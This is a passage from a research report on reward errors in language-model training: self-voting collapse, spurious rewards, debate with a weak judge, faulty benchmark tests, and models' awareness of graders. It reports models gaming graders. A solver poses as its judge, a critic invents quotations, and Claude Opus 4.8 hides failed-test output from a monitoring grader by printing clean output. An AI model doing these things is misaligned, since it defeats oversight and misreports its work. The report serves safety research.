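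### Correct answers that the model cannot confirm

Training can also include correct answers that the model cannot check. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in a 2023 talk that imitating such answers encourages models to make things up. If a person writes down a fact the model doesn't know, the model can only learn to answer confidently without knowing the answer. If the model does know the answer, training it to say "I don't know" teaches it to withhold what it knows. The Decoder, reporting on the talk, describes one of Schulman's two types of hallucination as a model's failure to express its uncertainty.

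The answers used in experiments with unknown facts are correct. But a model could hardly distinguish them from false answers about things outside its knowledge, so these experiments give some idea of what training on such errors might do.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with short factual questions and PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt, and for each set they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. They classed a fact as highly known if all ten of the most likely answers were right, and as maybe known if only some were. A fact was weakly known if none of the most likely answers was right but at least one random sample was, and unknown if the model never gave the correct answer. They then finetuned the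 model on training sets of equal size, one for each class.

| Facts in the training set | Accuracy on all test questions, stopped early → fully trained | Accuracy on highly known facts, stopped early → fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% → 40.0% | 98.7% → 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% → 43.2% | 98.4% → 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% → 35.4% | 95.0% → 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% → 25.8% | 95.6% → 55.8% |

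The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped at the best moment, removing the unknown facts from a mixed set made almost no difference. The harm came later, as the model finally memorised them. Gekhman and colleagues summarise the pattern with a linear formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × *K* − 8.3 × *U*

*K* is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer, and *U* is the share made up of unknown facts it has learned to answer. If the set is half known and half unknown, and the model has learned all the known facts and a tenth of the unknown ones, the formula gives 36.9 + 3.65 − 0.42, or about 40.1%. Once the model has learned the remaining unknown facts too, predicted accuracy falls to 36.4%.

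This matches Schulman's prediction that unknown facts lead to more false answers, but the reason may differ from his. The score counts correct answers, so it could fall either because the model guesses more readily or because it has lost access to what it knew. The steep fall on highly known facts suggests a loss. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) recreates the experiment and interprets the harm as forgetting. However, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites an analysis in which finetuned models that could not answer a question imitated the answers attached to unknown facts in their training data, which is closer to a learned habit of guessing.

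Gekhman and colleagues avoided invented facts because these might behave differently from real ones. Their unknown class also mixes ignorance with false belief. When asked where a place called Benedict is, the model named Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas on different attempts, so it had no settled belief. A model that named Texas every time would fall into the same class, but the correct answer would contradict its belief. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that such an update looks false to the model whether or not it is true.

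Training a model on facts that contradict what it has learned may do more damage than training it on new ones. *In Praise of Stubbornness* (2025) taught small, old GPT-2 models 2,000 facts, then 1,000 new ones, then 1,000 that contradicted the new ones. After the last step, the models had lost much of their knowledge of the first 2,000 facts, which were unrelated to the contradictions. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues saw no comparable loss in a far larger model, whose behaviour changed instead.

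One remedy is to train only on what the model already knows. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) breaks each example answer into claims and accepts the example only if the original model knows all of them. A filter based on what the model believes would remove errors the model recognises but keep those it believes, and it would also remove correct answers that might have fixed the model's mistakes.

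## Rewards built from the model's own answers

Some training methods take every label from the model itself. The model answers a question many times, its most common answer becomes the label, and each answer that matches earns a reward. When a label is wrong, it is usually because the model tends to give that wrong answer, so the method is close to using a grader that makes all the same mistakes as the model. Researchers have tried it mostly in mathematics, where a program can easily compare final answers.

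### Voting on the label

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known version, test-time reinforcement learning. The model writes 64 answers to a question that has no answer key. A program extracts the final result from each and takes the most frequent one as the label. Answers that match the label get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. Training then updates the model on 32 of the answers in the usual way. The next time the question comes up, the updated model writes new answers and the program takes a new label from them, so the labels change along with the model.

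*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with eight answers. The question is how many games Ted lost in a series of two-player games. Carl won 5 and lost none, James won 4 and lost 2, Saif won 1 and lost 6, and Ted won 4. The players won 14 games in total, so they also lost 14, and Ted lost 6 of those.

| Final answer | Times given | Reward from the vote | Advantage | Reward from the true answer | Advantage |
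|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | +1.73 | 0 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.38 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.38 |
| 6 (correct) | 1 | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +2.65 |
| No readable answer | 2 | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −0.38 |

The answers 3 and 4 tied, and the program picked 3. The label is wrong, but five of the eight rewards are right, because the 4s, the 10 and the two unreadable answers deserved nothing and got nothing. In general, if a share *s* of the answers match a wrong label and a share *c* are correct, then:

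share of rewards that are right = 1 − *s* − *c*

Here that is 1 − 2/8 − 1/8 = 5/8. A model whose wrong answers are widely scattered can therefore get mostly correct rewards from mostly incorrect labels. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, 37% of the labels were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. *TR-ICRL* (2026), which applies majority-vote rewards without retraining the model, reports that about 17% of labels and 72% of rewards were correct on the same problems.

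The early gains were large. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME problems it was trained on, without an answer key, and Llama 3.1 8B went from 4.6% to 10.0%. On MATH-500, Qwen improved almost as much as a copy trained on the correct answers. The trained models beat the majority vote of the models they started from, so training had done more than make them give their most common answer every time. The method worked less well where a model started with little relevant knowledge. Gains were smaller on harder problems, and Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero on AIME.

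### From agreement to collapse

With longer training on larger sets of questions, the gains reverse. Gupta and Joshi report that in one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the model's reward kept rising. In another, the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as its reward rose.

One explanation is that training strengthens the model's false beliefs. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), the source of the first of these runs, argues that all rewards a model derives from its own votes or confidence sharpen the preferences it already had. For example, suppose the majority answer earns 1, and training also penalises the model, with weight β, for moving away from its starting point. The policy that maximises reward minus penalty multiplies the original odds of the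 majority answer by e^(1/β). If β is 0.5, an answer that the model gave 40% of the time rises to about 83%, whether or not it is right. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting loop, in which a popular false answer wins the vote, earns the reward and wins by more in the next round.

Hardening can't account for a fall to 2.4%, however. A model that answered every question with whatever answer it originally gave most often would be about as accurate as its original majority vote, which is usually better than a single attempt. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the source of the second run, found that as its models collapsed, their final answers became less varied, until a model gave the same answer to every question in a batch, and then across batches.

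Such a model no longer reports its beliefs, but it still earns full reward because its eight answers are identical. A model that works honestly, and whose answers match the vote 60% of the time, averages only 0.6. When a model shares an error in a fixed answer key, answering honestly and answering to match the grader earn the same reward. Voting differs because the model's answers also determine the label, so it can earn more by giving the same answer every time than by answering correctly.

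Two ways of breaking the loop suggest how it works. Ye and colleagues let training adjust only the reasoning, not the words of the final answer, and made the reward proportional to the share of answers that agreed. Their models did not collapse, and Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.3% across nine benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when trained with true labels. Wang, Lu and colleagues kept ordinary voting but used the answer key to discard every question whose label was wrong, which also prevented the collapse. The two results are compatible if the loop needs both wrong labels, which let a stock answer win the vote when it is incorrect, and training that directly makes that answer more likely.

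Neither experiment shows that the model was trying to agree with itself. Training can strengthen a frequent answer without any reasoning about votes, just as it taught small models to write "python" for a faulty checker. These studies measure accuracy, reward and the variety of answers, but none tests a model's goals. One could test them by telling a collapsed model that a reliable answer key has replaced the vote. A model that sought agreement to earn reward should start solving problems again, if it still could, while one that had only acquired a habit would keep repeating its stock answer.

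The collapse shows that errors can change class during training. At first, many of the wrong labels match what the model believes. By the end, a geometry problem and a problem about games may have the same number as their label, and a model that had kept its mathematical knowledge could recognise that at least one label was wrong. Nobody has probed a collapsed model to find out whether it keeps that knowledge.

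A result from He and colleagues fits the claim about shared errors better. On small, specialised sets of questions, training a model on its own signals avoided collapse even when all of its initial preferences were wrong. Possibly the model soon gives the same answer every time to each of the few questions, so the advantages become zero and training stops changing it. This is weak support, since stable accuracy doesn't guarantee unchanged goals, but it suggests that shared errors alone need not ruin a model.

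### When a minority has the right answer

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate votes that go wrong because the model's most likely answer is wrong from votes that go wrong through bad luck in sampling. Only the first kind reflects a false belief. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. Seven samples will produce a wrong majority about 29% of the time, but 63 samples will do so only about 5% of the time. If the model is right just 40% of the time, going from seven samples to 63 raises the chance of a wrong majority from about 71% to about 95%. The vote then looks more decisive, and nobody can tell that it is wrong without outside information.

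An unlucky vote contradicts what the model usually believes, so the model doesn't fully share the error. Even a model that usually gets a question wrong may get it right in some attempts, and the vote then denies those attempts the reward. The model can't recognise this error from within a single attempt, because it can't see that most of its other attempts went wrong. But a model that understood the voting could sometimes guess. If it noticed that a mistake was easy to make on a problem, it would earn more reward by making the mistake than by avoiding it. This would be an odd kind of grader-following, in which the model predicts its own mistakes.

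Correct answers that often win the vote early in training can later almost disappear. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500 and examined the problems it got wrong at the end. Early on, the correct answer had won the vote on these problems about 58% of the time. By the last third of training, it almost never did. Some decline is inevitable because the problems were selected for ending with wrong answers, but the starting figure shows that many of these false beliefs became firm only during training. Average scores can hide such losses. Gupta and Joshi report that, across the three models in this study, 21.6% of problems were lost and only 0.7% newly learned, while overall accuracy stayed flat or rose.

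Wang, Lu and colleagues asked which wrong labels are most worth correcting. For each question, they compared the advantages that the vote produces with those that the true answer would produce:

corrective gap = √ Σ (advantage from the true answer − advantage from the vote)², summed over the answers

Applied to eight answers, the formula gives these values:

| The eight answers | Corrective gap |
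|---|---|
| All eight give the same wrong answer | 0 |
| Five give the same wrong answer, and none is right | 2.83 |
| The example about Ted's games | 4.41 |
| Five give the same wrong answer, and the other three are right | 5.66 |

An error shared by every sampled answer has no effect on training, because every answer gets the same reward. The gap is largest when every answer outside the wrong majority is correct, because training then favours the wrong answer over the right one. By this measure, the most damaging labels are the ones the model comes closest to recognising as wrong.

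Wang, Lu and colleagues first compared ways of choosing a limited number of wrong labels to correct. Correcting those with the largest gaps greatly reduced the collapse, while correcting wrong labels at random did not prevent it. In their main experiment, which supplied true labels for 20% of questions, choosing the questions by the gap raised Qwen3-8B-Base's average score on six benchmarks to 39.5%, compared with 35.5% for random choice and 36.5% for voting alone. Choosing by the gap brought no improvement for the smallest model, which has 1.7 billion parameters. The gap also reflects more than the harm a wrong label does. If some of the model's answers are right, the true label lets training reinforce them, but if none is right, the model learns nothing from it. Part of the benefit may therefore come from adding useful labels rather than from removing harmful ones.

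Calculating the gap requires the true answer, so the researchers also trained small classifiers to predict which votes were wrong and which of those were worth correcting. The classifiers used the model's internal activity, the spread of its answers and their length. With the classifiers' help, the same model reached 43.6%, close to the 44.6% it reached with true labels for every question. This suggests that many wrong votes can be detected from these signals. It doesn't show that the model itself could recognise them, because the classifiers were trained on true labels and used all eight answers at once.

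### Random and deliberately wrong rewards

Rising accuracy isn't good evidence that a model has learned from its rewards, either. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems.

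Gupta and Joshi describe three competing explanations. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change the probability of a word. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 0.85 can rise to 1, but training stops pushing it down at 0.68. Random pushes in both directions therefore tend to make likely words likelier. On this account, these pushes strengthened Qwen's existing tendency to reason in a style resembling computer code, which helps it with mathematics.

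Wu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On problems it had not seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Chen and colleagues reply that the effect of clipping is too small to provide a signal. They attribute the gains to the strength of the model and report gains in models outside the Qwen family too. The dispute remains open because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping rules.

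Leaked test problems may also have inflated the results of majority voting. Zuo and colleagues' most striking result comes from the same Qwen model on AIME 2024, a benchmark that Gupta and Joshi also consider contaminated. The gains on Llama models suggest that voting can help without leaked problems, though these gains were smaller on AIME. The problem is widespread, since 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

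Deliberately wrong rewards have a different effect from random ones. Zhu and Kang replaced correct labels with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels grew, by 1.5 points on average when 10% were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were. Some of these labels would have been the model's usual answer and others only occasional slips, so the experiment mixes errors the labels shared with the model and errors it might have recognised. It is also hard to produce a set of labels that are all wrong. In one set built from a model's answers that had been marked wrong, 16.4% were correct, because the official answers were incomplete or the program comparing them had failed.

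Zhu and Kang's model lost 9.8 points, even though every label was meant to be wrong, while the model trained by voting fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The experiments differ in other ways, but one likely reason is that Zhu and Kang's labels stayed fixed. A model trained on fixed wrong answers has to produce the particular wrong answer to each question, so a single stock answer would rarely earn reward. With voting, the labels come from the model's own answers, so any answer it repeats often enough becomes the one that training rewards.

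## Whether a widening capability gap makes recognisable errors more common

When a model's own votes supply its labels, training the model also changes the grader. With an outside grader, either one can improve while the other stays the same. The capability gap is the difference between what the model can recall or work out and what its grader can. As the gap widens, the model can stop making some mistakes it once shared with the grader, and it can then recognise them when the grader makes them. How far this strengthens the pull towards the grader depends on how many rewards are wrong, what share of those the model can recognise, and how strongly each one affects training.

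### How the three quantities combine

In the earlier example of 1,000 episodes, the model recognised 20 of the 60 reward errors and shared the other 40 with its grader, so following the grader earned 20 more than honest answers did. That difference is a product:

difference = reward errors × share the model recognises × average reward lost on each

Here the difference is 60 × 1/3 × 1 = 20. Now suppose the model learns from more text that it was wrong in 30 of the 40 cases where it shared the grader's mistake. The grader still makes the same 60 mistakes, but the model now recognises 50 of them, so the difference rises to 50. If the model gives the answers it believes, it is right in 990 episodes instead of 960 but earns 30 fewer points, 950 instead of 980.

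The grader can learn too:

| Model | Grader | Reward errors | Recognisable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | As before | 60 | 20 (33%) | 20 |
| Learns 30 facts | As before | 60 | 50 (83%) | 50 |
| Learns 30 facts | Learns the same 30 | 30 | 20 (67%) | 20 |
| Learns 30 facts | Learns the same 30 and stops making 15 of the original 20 recognisable errors | 15 | 5 (33%) | 5 |

If the grader learns the same facts as the model, the difference returns to 20, even though the share of errors the model recognises has doubled. The share can therefore rise while the pressure stays the same or even falls, as long as the total number of errors falls fast enough.

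Developers also give better models harder work. Suppose they add 200 difficult episodes to those in the last row. The grader misjudges 40 of them, and the model recognises 30 of these mistakes. The difference rises from 5 to 35, even though the grader is as accurate as before on the original episodes.

An honest model also loses less on each error when the grader is less predictable. If it loses 0.2 on average, its total loss over fifty recognisable errors is 10, half the original difference. Greater capability also doesn't always make a model follow its grader's mistakes. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger student models copied fewer of their supervisors' errors.

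### Why recognisable errors may become more common

The simplest reason recognisable errors would become more common is that developers reuse labels. If a company trains each new model on the same labels, the number of wrong labels stays fixed, but better-informed models recognise more of them.

The way developers choose tasks may make this worse. According to *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, an openly speculative essay about why models still cheat, companies look for training tasks that a model will probably fail on one try but pass at least once in 64. A task with a faulty test will seem hard whichever model attempts it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tasks have tests that usually reject correct work, and that a model mostly fails 500 of the 900 sound tasks. If developers keep only the tasks it mostly fails, 100 of the 600 they keep are faulty. A better model might mostly fail only 100 of the sound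 tasks, so half of the tasks kept for it would be faulty. As with SWE-Gym, discarding the tasks that the model never passes would remove only some of the faulty ones. The model would recognise such errors only if it could work out what the tests required.

Graders may also be weaker than the models they train. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) suggests that it is natural for one generation of models to judge the next. Cost is another reason to use a smaller judge, since the judge has to read every attempt, and in the paper's experiment it judged each one eight times.

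The essay raises a related worry about using language models to mark answers against a written list of criteria. The model being trained may be able to tell that an answer it has learned to write suits the list better than it suits the reader. The author suspects that the model then starts to act like a writer of such answers everywhere. This would be a recognisable error changing how a model sees itself, but the author offers no experiment to support it.

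A grader can miss more when a task is long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a case from internal use in which a second language model was supposed to stop Opus 4.8 from finishing work too early. This grader saw only the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript. When it kept objecting to failed tests, Opus 4.8 opened the script that produced the objections and decided that some of the failing tests did not reflect the quality of its solution. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and printed enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the grader's view.

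Anthropic calls attempts to bypass such graders very rare, and this one did not happen in training. Opus 4.8 also believed the grader was wrong to reject its work, so it was not simply trying to pass work it knew was bad. But the case shows that a model can find what a grader misses by reading how the grader works, without trial and error.

Training on long tasks may also fail to reward honesty. In the essay's hypothetical example, a model has run out of legitimate ideas on a coding task. A human engineer could tell whoever set the task that they were stuck, but many training environments may have no simulated user to tell. Others may reward giving up only in short, easy cases, such as a request to edit a file that doesn't exist. A model that discovers after ten million tokens that its task is impossible would then get no reward for saying so. It would recognise that the honest report was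 right but learn that only continued effort, legitimate or not, is rewarded. The author has no direct evidence that companies' environments have this flaw.

### Why they may not

In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight members of that team gave their personal views on Yudkowsky's list. One mostly agreed with item 20, on the predictable errors of human raters, but thought it misleading because "a major hope is to have your oversight process be smarter than the model". Such a process would still make systematic errors, but the model could not easily exploit them. In another comment, a member accepted Yudkowsky's description of raters but was unsure whether developers could build enough self-correction into the parts of human feedback that matter most.

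People overseeing a model can use AI assistants and tools that read its internal activity, so together they may know more than any one of them. In the example, better oversight would reduce the number of errors and could also reduce the share that the model recognises. But oversight would have to stay ahead of models for as long as they kept improving, and Arbital's example of a picture that may contain a hidden message shows that greater intelligence may not be enough if the overseer cannot reconstruct what the model was thinking.

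A grader may not need to match the model, because checking work is often easier than doing it. A DeepMind team member gave this reason for rejecting Yudkowsky's claim that no output people can check would be powerful enough to save the world. But the advantage depends on what the grader has to check. Kenton and colleagues' judge had to decide whether the final answer to a maths problem was correct. A flaw in the reasoning would cast doubt on the answer, but flawed reasoning can still produce the right number, so the judge might have to solve the problem itself.

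Models of the same generation or family also probably share many blind spots because they learned from similar text. When one such model judges another, the two should have more errors in common, and shared errors give the judged model no reason to change its beliefs. But a model may also be better at predicting a judge that resembles it. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the model still learned to exploit a judge from its own family.

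Finally, developers repair faulty environments. The essay quotes Sara Price of Anthropic, who says strengthening environments has been the company's main defence against reward hacking. It also cites reports that resistance to hacking is the most important criterion when companies decide whether to accept an environment. The author therefore thinks the proportion of leaky environments is probably falling, and is puzzled that reward hacking persists. One suggested explanation is that models learn never to give up, and find smaller and smaller holes in their graders as they get smarter. If so, repairs reduce the number of holes while growing capability increases the share that models find, and the net effect could go either way.

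### A critic to help a weak judge

Kenton and colleagues tested one way to strengthen oversight without a stronger grader. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as its judge, which stayed fixed during training. The model started slightly below the judge's score of about 66% on these problems but soon overtook it. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded the model for matching them.

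In the basic version, the model wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of the judge's eight votes that accepted it. In the debate version, a second copy of the model read the solution and wrote a critique before the judge voted. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The rewards from both roles trained the same network.

With the judge alone, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less. The solver learned to insert comments posing as the judge or a critic. Such comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. It also declared problems flawed and relied on authoritative language. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

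With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held steady after peaking at 74.7% on problems outside the training set. The peak was 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% with the answer key, so the critic recovered 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. The steadiness matters more in practice than the higher peak, because developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and they should stop training.

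A solver that poses as its judge appears to be seeking the judge's approval, but training could have reinforced such comments without the model working out why they were rewarded. The researchers also didn't test whether the solver knew which of its answers were wrong. In a separate run, they used the answer key to train the model to classify solutions as correct or incorrect, and it learned to do this accurately. This shows that the model could learn to spot such errors, but not that it spotted them while writing its own solutions.

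They then widened the gap by weakening the judge. They switched off its private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. The solver learned to exploit this judge faster than the normal one. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and letting the solver reply to the critic slowed it further. With both additions, the solver was nearly as accurate under the weak judge as under the normal judge with only a critic.

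This is the most direct evidence in this report that a larger gap leads to faster exploitation, and that a better process can make up for a weaker judge. But the researchers widened the gap by weakening the judge. A normal judge facing a far stronger model might fail in different ways.

The critic can also be rewarded in error, because it earns reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. The researchers had instructed some critics to confirm correct solutions, but these learned to quibble just like critics with openly adversarial instructions. Against the weakened judge, the critic often made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. It could see the solution, so it had the information it needed to recognise that reward for these claims was undeserved. Since the solver and critic shared one network, debate may have protected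 the solver's rewards from error while teaching the same network to mislead the judge as a critic.

In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this but stopped the critic from explaining subtle mistakes in full. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way. They report that Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment at about the same time and found that accuracy rose but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues say one key difference is that the starting model in that experiment could already solve most of its easier problems. They think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken the model artificially by limiting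 the length of its reasoning.

The judge's correct verdicts also shape what the solver learns. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, it did so at first but then learned to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy peaked at about the usual level. They think solving the problem was an easier way to win than misleading the judge. This may be more likely in mathematics, where there is a definite right answer to appeal to.

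### Faulty tests in published benchmarks

Developers rarely publish the tasks they train on, so the best-known counts of errors come from benchmarks, which test finished models. One such benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks that developers had long used to compare coding models. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, an article in The Decoder, reports that OpenAI audited 138 of the tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests for functions that the task description never mentioned.

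OpenAI chose these tasks because models kept failing them, so the rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 138 tasks make up 27.6% of the benchmark, so even if all the others were sound, about 16% of the benchmark would have a faulty test.

FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems from the research group Epoch AI, had similar trouble even though expert mathematicians had reviewed it. The essay reports errors in about a third of the official solutions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, though that figure may include errors outside the solutions.

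Neither benchmark is training data, so a faulty test in one gives a model a wrong score without teaching it anything. But the essay's author argues that FrontierMath is probably better made than the typical training environment. If so, errors in training could be at least as common. Zhang and colleagues found faulty tests in 55% of the SWE-Gym training tasks they judged. However, companies may check their private environments in ways that outsiders can't see.

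These audits measure only the first quantity. A model can recognise a wrong entry in an answer key if it can solve the problem and roughly knows what the key contains. A test for a function the task never mentions, like the hidden tests in SWE-Gym, is harder to recognise as an error. The essay argues that such tasks teach a model to find out the grader's criteria and work from those instead of from the request. A model that succeeds would then be able to recognise the error.

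### What Anthropic found in its own training runs

Anthropic has published evidence from the training of Claude Opus 4.8. It used another model to summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from across the training run, and researchers read a selection. The most notable finding was that the model mentioned graders, checkers and hidden tests more often than earlier models had. In about 0.1% of episodes, it speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's stated intent. For example, it sometimes chose what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch, or gave an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong.

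The last of these is close to the definition of grader-following, but 0.1% is not an estimate of how many recognisable errors the training contained. The review could find only cases where the model wrote down its speculation, and the model may have been mistaken about what the grader wanted. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison with earlier models is anecdotal.

Much of a model's thinking about graders may go unwritten. Højmark and colleagues cite a figure from the same system card, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. This is a broader category than the 0.1%, since a model can notice a grader and still do the task as intended. Anthropic found no matching rise in bad behaviour, and Opus 4.8 was more honest about its own work than its predecessors. But another Anthropic model, asked to review the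 assessment, pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested for playing along with training. Anthropic agreed that better measurements would be desirable.

For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one later model, Anthropic sorted its coding environments by how easily a model could exploit their graders. The researchers sampled 50 points in each transcript and used a tool to translate the model's internal activity at those points into short descriptions. A language model then judged whether the descriptions showed awareness of a grader. The researchers distinguished noting that a grader existed from planning how to satisfy it.

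Both kinds of awareness were more common in the environments at high risk of exploitation, and planning around a grader occurred almost only there. Almost none of this awareness appeared in the model's written reasoning. Because the translation tool can produce false output, the researchers also compared the transcripts' internal activity with the model's activity on sentences about being graded, and the two measures broadly agreed. In the high-risk environments, awareness rose during training, though noting a grader increased more than planning around one. Transcripts from Anthropic's internal use showed little of either.

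A model that plans around graders mostly when it can exploit them seems able to recognise where exploitation would increase its reward. But Anthropic classified the environments partly by their prompts and objectives, and many of the risky ones use another model to judge behaviour. Such tasks may lead a model to think about graders for reasons unrelated to reward errors.

To test whether the awareness affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with it. The model then earned less reward for its conduct and showed fewer habits that graders seemed to like, such as flagging minor decisions as judgement calls or saying it had followed the user's instructions. The substance of its code changed little. Anthropic concludes that the effects were mostly superficial and saw no sign of serious harm to the model's alignment, but it did not test whether increasing the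 awareness would make the model exploit its graders more. The version it analysed also differs from the released model in important ways.

These results don't show how the three quantities change from one generation of models to the next. Researchers have tracked the first only within training runs where they had the right answers, as when Kenton and colleagues' judge became less reliable while the solver learned to exploit it. Each benchmark audit examined a test at only one point in time. The argument about a widening gap depends most on the second quantity, the share of wrong rewards that models can recognise, and nobody has published a measurement of it over time.

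The evidence for the third is only indirect. Awareness of graders rose during Anthropic's training, and the grader gap rose during o3's. Either increase could come from more errors, better recognition of them, stronger effects, or training that teaches models about graders even when every reward is correct. Højmark and colleagues forecast that reward-seeking will increase as companies do more reinforcement learning and models come to understand their situation better.

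The second quantity would be fairly easy to measure. Researchers could mix training labels that an audit had shown to be wrong with correct ones, and ask successive models which labels they would dispute. Probing each model's internal activity could catch some of the errors that the model recognised but did not report.
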